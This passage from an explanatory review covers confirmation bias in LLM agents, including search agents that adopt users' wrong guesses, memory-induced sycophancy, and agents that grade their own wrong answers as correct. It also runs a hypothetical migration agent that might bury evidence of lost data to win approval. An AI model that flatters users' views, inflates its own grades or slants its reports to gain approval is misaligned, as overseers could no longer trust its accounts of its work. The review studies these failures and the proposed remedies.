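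In a related test, the researchers summarised the same dead-end work in the prompt and described it either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference for any model, so the agents' persistence doesn't appear to come from defending their own work. A simpler explanation is that a language model tends to continue the pattern already in its context window. By contrast, people in an experiment by Carlson and colleagues stopped misremembering their selfish decisions when they were no longer responsible for them, though the two experiments measure different things.

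### A number-guessing game

Other researchers study confirmation bias without documents or search engines, using a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes other triples and learns whether each one fits. Wason's players saw 2, 4, 6 and tended to guess a narrow rule such as "even numbers increasing by two". They proposed triples like 8, 10, 12, which fit both that guess and the true rule, "any increasing numbers".

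Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models 80 games of this kind, with 16 different rules. A model stated its current guess before each of its 45 tests. The researchers called a test compatible if the triple fitted the model's guess and incompatible if it didn't. Their measure of confirmation bias is the ratio

$$\text{I:C} = \frac{\text{number of incompatible tests}}{\text{number of compatible tests}}$$

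counted up to the first correct guess, or over the whole game if the model never found the rule. A lower ratio means more confirmation bias by this measure.

The paper reports eleven sets of results from eight models, because the researchers ran three of them both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the standard instructions, the ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model proposed more compatible tests than incompatible ones. At 0.14, a "yes" could contradict the model's guess in only about one test in eight. Success rates ranged from 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

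Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often, but the ratio only partly explains their success. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33 to 41 per cent even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The model evidently improved at something besides choosing incompatible tests, perhaps at thinking of possible rules.

### When testing for a "yes" makes sense

It is sometimes reasonable to prefer testing cases that should fit a hypothesis, because a case that turns out not to fit can prove the hypothesis wrong. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) distinguishes this kind of test, called a positive test, from an attempt to protect the hypothesis.

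In one of Jhaveri and colleagues' games, the starting triple is −1, −21, −81, which fits several rules, including "each number is smaller than the one before" and "the last number is the smallest". The first rule is narrower, because every triple that fits it also fits the second.

Suppose the player guesses the narrow rule but the broad one is true. Every positive test, such as 9, 6, 3, will get a "yes", so positive tests alone will never reveal the mistake. A test outside the guess, such as 5, 9, 2, also gets a "yes", which proves the guess wrong. Now suppose the player guesses the broad rule but the narrow one is true. Then 5, 9, 2 is a positive test, and the answer "no" refutes the guess. Tests outside the guess would all get a "no", as the player expects. When two rules overlap only partly, either kind of test may reveal a wrong guess.

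Navarro and Perfors showed in *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy* that positive testing is close to the best strategy when each possible hypothesis covers less than half of all cases. Many practical hypotheses are this narrow. An agent that suspects an expired security certificate should check the certificate's date, which is a positive test that could immediately rule out the suspicion. It would usually learn much less from checking components at random.

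Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection but keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) criticise them in *FALSIFYBENCH* for not tracking how each guess relates to the true rule. In the game they designed to track this, the player sees three items from a narrow category, such as vertebrates, and has to discover a broader one, such as animals. Another model then compares each guess with the true category.

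For almost all of the 12 models tested, more than half of the guesses were too narrow, so only a test that didn't fit the guess could refute it. Models that relied more on positive tests succeeded less often (correlation −0.78). GPT-5.2-Chat used positive tests 27 per cent of the time and won 75 per cent of its games. The models without extended reasoning used them 66 to 82 per cent of the time, and the best of these won 41 per cent of its games. This is good evidence that positive testing hurt the models in this game, but Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the game to make it a poor strategy.

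Luna's searches for the suggested author by name are positive tests. They would work well if wrong answers usually had no support, because a search for a wrong answer would then find nothing. But in Xiao and Yu's worlds, the wrong answer always had three supporting documents, so a search by name was likely to find support whether or not the user was right.

The migration agent knows that many trials of the new database system succeeded, so a search for successful trials will find some even if the system is unreliable. A search for failed trials is more informative, because the agent would expect to find few or none if the system were sound.

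### Asking agents to look for counter-evidence

An agent's search can be one-sided without being motivated, so an instruction might be enough to correct it. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. In "Think-in-Opposites", they told the model to pick a feature of the previous triple and test a triple with the opposite feature. In "Dual-Goal", they asked it to discover two rules at once, one for triples called DAX and one for all the others, called MED. A triple that doesn't fit the DAX rule is then a positive test of the MED rule.

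The paper reports that these prompts raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent, figures that match the average for the six runs with thinking. In the five runs without thinking, Think-in-Opposites raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points, while Dual-Goal lowered it by about 6.

Running more incompatible tests did not always raise the success rate. In another experiment, the researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and told them that all were equally likely. Think-in-Opposites then raised the 14-billion-parameter model's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79 per cent. The prompt may therefore have helped in the original game partly by getting the models to come up with new rules, which they don't need to do when they are given a list.

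Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on their own responses to the Think-in-Opposites prompt. Without the prompt, the trained Qwen3-32B found the rule in 64 per cent of games, up from 41 per cent. It also improved from 57 to 77 per cent on a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine. The gains for the smaller Qwen3-8B on these two tasks were not statistically significant.

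Xiao and Yu separately tested two added instructions in document-search trials where the user offered a wrong guess. One told the agent to search explicitly for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table gives the changes in percentage points compared with trials that had the same wrong guess but no added instruction.

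| Model | Seek disconfirming evidence: opened it | Seek disconfirming evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
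| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Asking for disconfirming evidence reversed almost all of Sol's 42.0-point loss and most of Luna's. Telling them to read both sides helped about half as much. That instruction applies only to answers the agent has already seen, and an agent that has searched only for Maren Corvane may not know there is another candidate.

With the instruction, GLM-5 became much more accurate but opened hardly any more counter-evidence. It had usually opened that evidence already, so the instruction probably changed how it used what it read. Its accuracy rose by 30.1 points, more than the 21.2 points it had lost when the user offered a guess, so the instruction did more than offset the effect of the guess.

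MiniMax opened more counter-evidence when told to look for it, but became less accurate. Xiao and Yu don't establish why. If the model had already reached the right answer, the instruction would have sent it looking for evidence against that answer. Each world contained three documents that could mislead it, and a model that weighs sources badly may abandon a correct answer after reading them.

Xiao and Yu treat these comparisons as exploratory and did not run them on every model. Their documents were also much shorter than most real notes, and the wording labelled them more clearly. Still, the results suggest that developers should find out where an agent fails before choosing an instruction. An instruction to search for failed trials could help the migration agent if it had never found the note about lost data, but might do little if it had read the note and dismissed it.

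### Results for newer models

These studies tested several generations of models. Jhaveri and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and other models of that period. Bertolazzi and colleagues included GPT-5.2-Chat and GLM-5, while Xiao and Yu's newest models were GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5. None of the studies covers the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released.

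Newer models do not consistently show less confirmation bias. GPT-5.2-Chat was among the models least inclined to positive testing in the category game, but the later GPT-5.6 models had the largest losses when a user suggested a wrong answer. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse. A model might test its own guesses well in a game where that is clearly the goal, but still put a user's guess directly into a search query.

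Extended reasoning has mixed effects too. *DERELAB* (2026) measured how well models revise conclusions that hold by default but may have exceptions. GPT-5.1 updated correctly 97 per cent of the time when new evidence agreed with its conclusion, but only 3.5 per cent of the time when it conflicted. A model variant with extended reasoning showed almost no gap. In the number game, by contrast, turning on thinking made all three Qwen3 models propose a smaller share of incompatible tests.

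## Do agents' stored memories reinforce earlier conclusions?

Stored memories often reinforce earlier conclusions, even when better evidence is available. In experiments, models gave worse answers after reading a user's old opinions, and models that graded their own answers marked many wrong ones as right. Agents can also overstate a conclusion when they save it to memory, by leaving out doubts or turning one unlucky failure into a rule. The harm depends heavily on the model and the memory system.

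The wrong guesses described in the previous section came from the current conversation or from the agent's own first answer. A memory store can retrieve such a guess months later, in response to a neutral question.

### A user's old opinions

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, call this problem memory-induced sycophancy. In their example, a user asks whether the Great Wall is visible from space. The question is neutral, but the agent's memory contains an earlier remark that the user was taught in school that the wall is visible. The agent may treat that remark as evidence.

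The researchers first put misleading memories of this kind directly into the prompt, before factual questions. All three models they tested became less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell the most, from 56.1 to 40.2 per cent, while the share of its answers that agreed with the misleading claim rose from 24.3 to 52.3 per cent.

An agent could avoid these errors by ignoring everything it knows about the user, but then it couldn't personalise anything. The benchmark therefore tests five skills:

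- answering factual questions without treating the user's views as evidence (liking a city does not make it a capital);
- keeping a preference within its scope (a taste for concise writing should not remove required details from a team report);
- following verified evidence when it conflicts with a memory (a favourite laptop should not outrank one with better specifications);
- using the current version of a preference that has changed;
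- using a valid preference to improve a recommendation.

In the full benchmark, the memories come up during long simulated conversations, and each memory system has to store and retrieve them itself. Xiang and colleagues tested seven systems with two models. On the factual questions, every system made both models less accurate than they were without memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 74.3 per cent without memory and between 56.3 and 63.4 per cent with it.

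Stored preferences can affect actions too. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's private habits, such as skimming novels, and then a professional task, such as merging a large product catalogue. An agent might then choose "quick" validation for the merge when the task called for "comprehensive". Across eight models, such memories worsened 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral memories. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers repeatedly revised each scenario to make the effect as large as possible. They also found that memory systems often stored a habit without its context, so a remark about novels became a general instruction.

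### Missing evidence and misused evidence

An agent that sides with an old opinion may not have retrieved the evidence against it, or may have retrieved the evidence and disregarded it. Xiang and colleagues distinguished these two cases in their conflict task, where the conversations contain both a user's preference and objective evidence against it. The table gives results for three memory systems, all using the small model Qwen3-8B.

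| Memory system | What it retrieved | Share of cases | Accuracy in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightMem | User's preference only | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | User's preference only | 51.5% | 6.5% |
| Mem0 | Both | 40.5% | 36.4% |
| Mem0 | Evidence only | 3.3% | 70.0% |
| A-Mem | Both | 100.0% | 25.9% |

LightMem usually failed before any evidence reached the model. It may have dropped the evidence when it condensed the conversation, or stored it but ranked it too low to be retrieved. To tell which, a researcher would have to check whether the evidence was stored and how it was ranked, as some benchmarks do.

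A-Mem always retrieved both the evidence and the user's preference, and the model still answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly. Mem0 had both problems. Its accuracy was 70.0 per cent when it retrieved only the evidence and 36.4 per cent when it retrieved both, which suggests that the preference lowered accuracy even when the evidence was present. The size of the gap is uncertain because Mem0 retrieved only the evidence in very few cases, and those cases involved different questions from the rest.

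A stronger model can largely overcome the misuse. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark, and it answered every conflict question correctly with A-Mem. But it couldn't make up for a poor memory system, averaging 46.9 per cent over all five tasks with LightMem, compared with 85.8 per cent with A-Mem. Xiao and Yu similarly found that the same model almost always answered correctly once it had opened counter-evidence, but often failed to find any.

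Suppose the migration agent's store contains the manager's remark from the spring that the new system is "rock solid". If the retriever returns that remark together with the trial note about lost data, a strong model will probably trust the trial note. If it returns only the remark, better reasoning won't help much.

### Limiting what a memory may influence

The simplest remedy for misuse is to tell the model to use memory only when appropriate. When Xiang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash this instruction and the full conversation, its accuracy on the conflict task rose by 31.6 percentage points. But the same instruction lowered its accuracy on personal recommendations by 13 to 21 points, depending on the memory system. Asking "Are you sure?" after each answer lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points.

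Accurate memories can lead agents to wrong answers, so deleting false ones would not be enough either. Ning and colleagues selected test cases in which every retrieved memory was accurate and relevant. Adding the memories still cut accuracy from 96.0 to 77.3 per cent, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The cases came from benchmarks designed to provoke such errors, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

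In one of their examples, an agent remembers that the user is a cardiologist. This memory should affect how technical an explanation is, but it should not make the agent recommend the treatment the user prefers when the patient's test results favour another.

MemAdapter, the remedy Ning and colleagues propose, leaves retrieval alone and tries to control what the model does with each memory. It works in three steps:

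1. The model imagines several tasks in which the memory might come up, and writes down what the memory could and could not justify in each.
2. It compares these limits with the actual request and writes an instruction for each memory, such as "use this to choose the vocabulary, not the treatment".
3. It answers, and checks that each main part of the answer has a source and stays within the instructions.

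With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Mem0, MemAdapter raised accuracy from 44.6 to 87.9 per cent on the three tasks in which memory should not decide the answer. The best competing method reached 63.6 per cent. With A-Mem, MemAdapter led by only 91.2 per cent to 90.8. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about three points on average with A-Mem but lost nine on personal recommendations, so the trade-off remains.

The gain with LightMem is the hardest to interpret. Accuracy on the same three tasks rose from 32.1 to 88.8 per cent, even though LightMem seldom retrieved the deciding evidence in the earlier test. MemAdapter runs after retrieval, so it cannot restore a missing record. It may have worked there mainly by making the model give less weight to the user's preference, which helps on tasks where following that preference is always wrong. Giving less weight to the manager's remark would make the migration agent more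 cautious, but it would not supply the missing information about the lost data.

### When an agent grades its own work

An agent can also reinforce its own conclusions by grading the result of a task, storing the record with that grade and reusing it later. In experiments with MemRL, which ranks records partly by past reward, the grade came from outside the agent, for example from whether a program passed its tests. Ordinary tasks often have no such test, so the agent or a similar model has to do the grading.

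*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models marked their own wrong answers to factual questions as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 31 per cent of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 for 41 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini for 54 per cent. The researchers' method of determining the right answers varied slightly between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

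An inflated grade can give a wrong record more influence. If the retriever ranks by grade, it will select the record more often. If the agent sees the grade, it may rely on the record more.

For the first effect, suppose a memory store holds $W$ wrong records and $R$ right ones. An honest grader gives each wrong record 0 and each right record 1. A lenient grader gives the wrong ones $b$ instead, where $b$ is at most 1. The retriever selects a record with grade $Q$ with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$. The temperature $T$ controls how much grades matter: the lower it is, the more strongly the retriever prefers high grades. The lenient grades then multiply the wrong records' share of retrievals by

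$$A = \frac{e^{b/T}\,(W + R\,e^{1/T})}{W e^{b/T} + R\,e^{1/T}}$$

With 10 wrong records, 90 right ones, $b = 0.8$ and $T = 0.5$, honest grading gives each wrong record a weight of $e^0 = 1$ and each right one a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.39$. The wrong records then have 10 out of a total weight of 675, or 1.5 per cent. Lenient grading raises each wrong record's weight to $e^{1.6} \approx 4.95$, which brings their combined share to about 50 out of 715, or 6.9 per cent. This is about 4.7 times their share under honest grading. The increase cannot exceed a factor of $e^{b/T} \approx 4.95$, a limit it approaches when wrong records are rare.

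The multiple compares lenient grades with perfect ones. Even these inflated grades are better than none, because a retriever that ignored grades would give the 10 wrong records 10 per cent of the retrievals. If $b$ rose to 1, their share would also be 10 per cent. In this model, inflation can cancel the benefit of ranking by grade, but it cannot make a wrong record more likely to be retrieved than a right one. A real grader could do worse, for instance by marking down correct answers that look unusual.

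The second effect, trust, does not depend on how the retriever ranks records. If an agent gives twice as much weight to a record marked "correct", inflation doubles the influence of every wrong record that gets that mark. When both effects are present, their factors multiply.

### How errors feed back

Asadolahi and colleagues then studied the whole loop on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, their agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes, wrote a query, graded it and stored the result. The retriever did not use the grades, but the agent could see them, so inflated grades could affect its queries only by changing how much it trusted the retrieved episodes.

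The researchers estimated that the agent would get 32 per cent of questions wrong if all the records it trusted were correct. It approved 76 per cent of its wrong queries and 90 per cent of its right ones. In 100 such questions, it would therefore approve about 24 wrong queries and 61 right ones, so 28 per cent of the records it trusted would be wrong.

Those records then cause further errors. The agent's error rate rose by about 0.38 percentage points for each additional percentage point of trusted but wrong records among those it retrieved. If $p$ is the fraction of trusted records that are wrong and $e$ is the agent's error rate, the loop settles where

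$$p = \frac{0.76\,e}{0.76\,e + 0.90\,(1-e)}, \qquad e = 0.32 + 0.38\,p$$

The solution is $p \approx 0.45$. In the actual store, 42 per cent of trusted records were wrong, much closer to this prediction than to the 28 per cent expected without feedback. The feedback loop therefore made the store considerably worse, but the error rate levelled off below half.

The 0.38 figure comes from comparing questions within the runs. Hard questions could both have more bad records and be answered wrongly more often. But the relationship held within each level of difficulty, so difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it.

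The researchers built LUCID to correct the grades. It looks for signs of error that it can detect without knowing the right answer. It flags a record if the query crashes, gives different results when repeated, returns nothing when the question implies that there is an answer, or searches for a name that isn't in the question. The last sign suggests that the agent copied the name from an old record. LUCID lowers the grades of flagged records but doesn't delete them, so the agent can still use them as examples of what not to do. About 90 per cent of the records it flagged were wrong.

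Averaged over two runs, the agent answered 52.4 per cent of questions correctly without memory, 54.0 per cent with self-graded memory and 56.9 per cent with LUCID. The inflated grades therefore removed much of the benefit of memory but did not make it harmful overall.

### Who can check the grades?

LUCID's signs are specific to database queries. A more general approach is to have a second model regrade the records, but this works poorly if both models make the same mistakes.

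Let $b$ now be the agent's grading error on a record (its grade minus the true value), and split the checker's error into $\beta b + \eta$. The number $\beta$ measures how far the checker repeats the agent's errors, and $\eta$ is the part of its error unrelated to them. Suppose the system moves each stored grade part of the way towards the checker's grade. Asadolahi and colleagues show that the most it can reduce the variance of the grading errors is

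$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\text{Var}(b)^2}{(1-\beta)^2\,\text{Var}(b) + \text{Var}(\eta)}$$

If the unrelated errors vary as much as the agent's own, a checker can remove half of the variance at $\beta = 0$, a fifth at $\beta = 0.5$, and none at $\beta = 1$. The researchers call error independence a necessary condition for correcting the grades, but under their formula partial independence still gives a partial benefit.

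One experiment tested several checkers on factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had graded itself. The stored grades initially had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised this only to 0.32, while a checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. GPT-5.4's errors had a correlation of 0.31 with Haiku's, compared with 0.05 for the evidence-based checker's errors. But the evidence-based checker was also far more accurate, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from its errors being more independent of Haiku's.

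Adding more judges did not solve the problem. When three models from the GPT-5.4 family all gave the same verdict on one of Haiku's answers, they were right only 21 per cent of the time. If the migration agent wrote a favourable report and graded it highly, a second language model might approve it for the same reasons. Comparing the number of billing records before and after a trial would be a more independent check.

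### Credit for records that did nothing

Even a correct grade for a task can raise the score of a useless record. An agent usually retrieves several records at once, and systems such as MemRL give them all the same reward if the task succeeds, so a useless record retrieved with two useful ones gains as much as they do. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the memory-reward trap in *RoMeRL*. They prove that with more trials, a record's utility score becomes a more precise estimate of how well tasks go when the agent retrieves that record, but the score still does not isolate the record's own contribution.

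Occasionally choosing records at random could help an agent retrieve a warning whose low score is undeserved. However, Yang and colleagues found that more exploration allowed more records to earn a score but made the agent perform worse. They attribute this to weakly relevant records that gained credit by accident.

The system keeps at most four records for each recurring task, two from successes and two from failures. In each pair, one record is long-standing and the other reflects recent changes. Across three benchmarks, the system scored 2.9 percentage points higher than the strongest competitor tested on all of them. Because successes and failures are stored separately, a run of successes cannot push out every failure, though this system too might count the note about lost data as a success.

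### Doubts that disappear from the notes

Many memory systems condense conversations into short statements of fact, which can leave out doubts expressed in the conversation. If a doubt was never stored, the agent can't retrieve it later.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with Mem0 and LangMem, two widely used memory products. Each conversation mentioned that a colleague named Alice had administrator access, which she later lost in a session that the memory system was not given. Both products stored her access as a plain fact, with no sign that it might be out of date. An agent relying on these memories then wrongly granted 69 per cent of her requests with Mem0 and 75 per cent with LangMem. When the conversation included her loss of access, both products updated the memory and the agent wrongly granted none. Each condition had only 16 requests, so the contrast matters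 more than the exact percentages.

The wording of a memory can affect whether an agent acts on it. Kwon gave five models the same false claim in different forms. All five wrongly granted 81 per cent of Alice's requests when told that "Alice's clearance is admin". When told that she was "probably" an administrator, two Claude models wrongly granted none, and the other three between 24 and 40 per cent.

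In another test, Kwon planted tentative remarks in conversations, and Mem0 and LangMem rewrote all of them as confident facts. A simple store that saved each message word for word kept the tentative wording every time.

Restoring the doubt afterwards is harder. An instruction not to trust the memory made every model refer all decisions to a human, even when the memory was correct. But when three of the models could consult a reliable staff directory as well as the memory, they made the right decision every time.

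Dropping doubts can favour either side. "The failed restore was probably a one-off" could become "The failed restore was a one-off", which would support the migration. "The network fault may have caused data loss" could equally become "The system loses data", which would count against it. Either way, the agent's first interpretation becomes more certain than the evidence justified, and a later search returns only the certain version.

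### Lessons drawn from luck

Some agents store advice as well as facts. After each task, a model writes a short lesson for future runs. If the result was partly due to luck, the lesson may be wrong even though the agent did everything right.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records every night. Each task had two tools. The better one had succeeded in 80 to 93 per cent of past runs and the worse one in 50 to 70 per cent. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full success record, the latest failure and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

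Across 11 models, agents given the lesson chose the worse tool in an average of 11.6 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Both groups had information about the failure and the same success record, so the difference came from the lesson.

Individual models differed widely from the average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1 per cent of the time after reading its own lesson. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Opus wrote that a single failure was to be expected at the tool's known success rate, and advised keeping the tool.

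Switching tools was not always a clear mistake. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the record stated that failures were independent. It was about 18 points in the other half, where a recent failure might have signaled a continuing fault. Some of the effect may therefore be caution about a continuing fault, which the record did not rule out in those tasks, although the lesson contained no information that the session lacked.

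In one example from Nakayashiki, Qwen had advised switching to the other tool immediately when one fails. That advice is sensible in the middle of a run, but in the next session the agent applied it at the start of a new run and chose the worse tool first.

A lucky success had almost no such effect. When the worse tool happened to succeed, the agent reused it in 0.4 per cent of cases with the resulting lesson, compared with 0.3 per cent with an irrelevant note. The instructions to the writer may explain part of the difference. After a failure, the writer was told to explain why the run had failed and how to prevent it, which implies that something needed to change. Using one neutral instruction for both outcomes, and allowing the writer to say that nothing needed to change, reduced choices of the worse tool after a chance failure from 11.6 to 3.1 per cent. Asking the writer to judge the decision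 by what was known beforehand reduced them to 7.5 per cent.

All the failures in this experiment were accidents. The same instructions might also stop an agent from learning that a tool really has broken, but Nakayashiki did not test this.

These results are opposite to the bias that the migration agent's goal would produce. An agent seeking approval might overlook a failed trial, but one that writes a lesson from the trial might reject a good system because of one accident.

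### Keeping rival conclusions in the store

A hasty conclusion can also persist because the agent may never retry what it has rejected. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, give the example of an agent whose calls to an online service keep timing out, perhaps only because the service is temporarily limiting requests. The agent stores "API X failed" and avoids the service from then on.

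Their system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations, each with a confidence score. When a new observation supports an explanation that is already in the store, its score changes from $p$ to

$$p' = \min\bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\; 0.99\bigr)$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the new evidence, between 0 and 1. An explanation at 0.7 that receives evidence of strength 0.5 rises to 0.85. The cap prevents any explanation from becoming certain. If an observation supports a rival explanation instead, the score drops to 0.25, but the explanation stays in the store. When the topic comes up again, the system returns up to four explanations together with their scores.

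Liao and colleagues tested whether this helps an agent recover from a bad memory by inserting false conclusions into the stores of agents working in a simulated household. BeliefMem corrected them almost twice as often as a version that kept only one conclusion per topic. On ordinary household tasks, BeliefMem succeeded 58.7 per cent of the time, against 54.0 per cent for the strongest competing system. With GPT-4o-mini, its lead on questions about long conversations was smaller, at 42.4 against 41.0 out of 100.

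A language model supplies the scores, and Liao and colleagues describe them as confidence scores that nobody has calibrated against actual frequencies. The update rule treats each observation as independent evidence. Three timeouts during a single outage, each with a strength of 0.7, would raise the score for "API X failed" to 0.97, although they amount to little more than one piece of evidence. The system can also keep only those explanations that the model generated when it wrote the record.

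BeliefMem's retrieval could still counter a one-sided search. The retriever scores the topic rather than each conclusion, so a hopeful query about network failures would return both "the system loses data when the network drops" and "the test network was faulty". It would not help if the agent searched only for speed and ease of use, because the lost data would be filed under a topic the query missed.

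## When does one-sided retrieval count as motivated reasoning?

Under the most workable definition, one-sided retrieval is motivated if it depends on which conclusion the agent's goal favours, and not just on how the goal is worded. Few experiments on language models apply that standard. In one large replication, cues that produce motivated reasoning in people did not produce the human pattern in models. Models playing a partisan role and some models trained with rewards do show something like it. But most of this research examines how models treat evidence they are given, not which records they look up.

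### Three readings

Suppose the migration agent retrieves mostly clean trials when the manager wants approval, and mostly failed trials when she wants a rejection. People could reasonably disagree about whether this is motivated reasoning.

On a functional reading, retrieval is motivated if changing the preferred conclusion changes which records come back, while the question and the memory store stay the same. Psychologists applied much the same standard to people in the experiments on introversion and extraversion. Investigators can measure this without first settling whether a language model can want anything. But the definition is too broad, because it would include a plain keyword search if the manager typed "successful trials" when hoping for approval and "failed trials" when hoping for a rejection.

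A stricter reading requires the agent itself to have a stake. Reaching the conclusion must advance something the agent is pursuing, and the agent must retrieve favourable records for that reason. The best argument for this reading is practical. A neutral query removes the slant if a hopeful query is its only cause, but an agent with a stake might still reach the same conclusion, for instance by opening only the favourable files or stopping the search early. However, investigators mostly have to infer what an agent is pursuing from the same behaviour they are trying to explain.

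On a deflationary reading, one-sided retrieval involves no motive. Words from the goal end up in the query, the retriever matches them, and the language model continues in whatever way its training made likely. We know such mechanisms exist because GPT-5.6 Luna missed most of the counter-evidence after copying a user's wrong guess into its queries. If these mechanisms explain the one-sided retrieval, there is little reason to add a motive. But habits learned in training can explain almost any behaviour after the fact, so anyone who favours this reading should say in advance which habits they mean.

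### Rewording the goal

The readings lead to different predictions if the manager rewords her request while wanting the same outcome. She could write "get this migration approved" or "make sure the board doesn't reject this migration as a failure". Both favour the same conclusion, but the second shares more words with the notes on failed trials.

| Reading | What the agent should retrieve after the rewording | What would count against the reading |
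|---|---|---|
| Functional | Mostly clean trials, as before | The slant changes with the wording |
| Stake | Mostly clean trials, even if the agent has to find them another way | The slant disappears once the query is neutral |
| Deflationary (word overlap) | More failed trials, because the query now resembles them | The slant is the same for very different wordings |
| Deflationary (training habits) | Clean trials for familiar phrasings, anything for unusual ones | The slant survives unusual ways of stating the goal |

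Retrieving the same notes for both messages would count against simple word overlap as the explanation, but it wouldn't prove that the agent has a stake. A model that has learned the two sentences mean the same thing may write the same query for both. To test for a stake, the manager could keep her original words but add that the board has already made its final decision. Nothing would then depend on the form, so a slant caused by a stake should shrink.

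A change in results between a single pair of wordings would also be hard to interpret. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the political leanings researchers measure by prompting may depend on how they ask, as well as on the model. A reasonable rule is to call retrieval motivated when the slant follows the preferred conclusion across many wordings. Whether the agent has a stake can remain open until someone blocks the obvious route to that conclusion and checks whether the slant persists.

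### Models with and without a political identity

Researchers commonly study directional goals through political opinions, because people often want to agree with their own party. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four published experiments with ten "base" language models, by which they mean ordinary chat models with no assigned persona.

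The original experiments had 8,558 human participants. In one, people read about a 2007 energy law. Some were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which was meant to give them a directional goal. Others were told they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to give them an accuracy goal. The directional prompt moved people closer to their party's position, while the accuracy prompt made no detectable difference.

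Pate and colleagues gave the models the same information and questions. For each experiment, they compared how support for the policy varied across conditions in people and in each model. They measured the similarity using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of results have the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. Of the 22 correlations they could calculate, only three were statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53.

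Another 18 correlations are missing because the models gave too few usable answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 is missing from all four experiments. Some models also declined to answer more often under particular conditions. In the energy-law experiment, Claude 3 Haiku had high rates of missing answers only when the prompt contained the directional cue, which is where a motivated shift should have appeared.

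These results are good evidence that such models can't replace people in this kind of survey, but weaker evidence about motivated reasoning. The correlations measure how closely a model's responses resemble people's, so a model that reacted strongly to the cues but in a different pattern would also score low. A model without a persona also has no party, so telling it that it will have to justify its party affiliation doesn't make one conclusion more useful to it than another.

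Models respond differently when the prompt gives them an identity. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to act as a social media user who was neutral, left-leaning or right-leaning. Models with the neutral persona generally didn't endorse messages that contained persuasion techniques. Partisan personas made endorsements more polarised, particularly for those messages. Pate and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which personas biased models in ways that resembled motivated reasoning. One assigned traits such as political affiliation and gender, and the other assigned an occupation and a goal.

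A persona may not be enough to reproduce the human pattern, however. Pate and colleagues gave some of their models demographic descriptions and repeated an experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, but the results still did not match people's. This doesn't directly contradict the studies in which a persona changed a model's judgments, because the experiment mainly tested reactions to politicised science and the researchers again compared the results with human averages.

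It is also unclear how to interpret persona effects. A prompt to act as a partisan is a request for text that a partisan might write, which could include accepting weak arguments from that side. On the functional reading, this is motivated reasoning because changing the persona changes the judgment. On the stake reading, it may not be, because the character may have a stake that the model lacks, just as a novelist can write a biased juror's thoughts without caring about the verdict.

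Researchers also have to separate the effect of the model's persona from deference to the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes a design that does this, in which one set of tests varies whether the user reveals a political identity and whether they state an opinion, and another adds a persona for the model. An experiment with the migration agent would similarly have to separate the effect of a manager who hopes for approval from the effect of a system prompt that makes the agent responsible for getting it.

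### Defending an earlier choice

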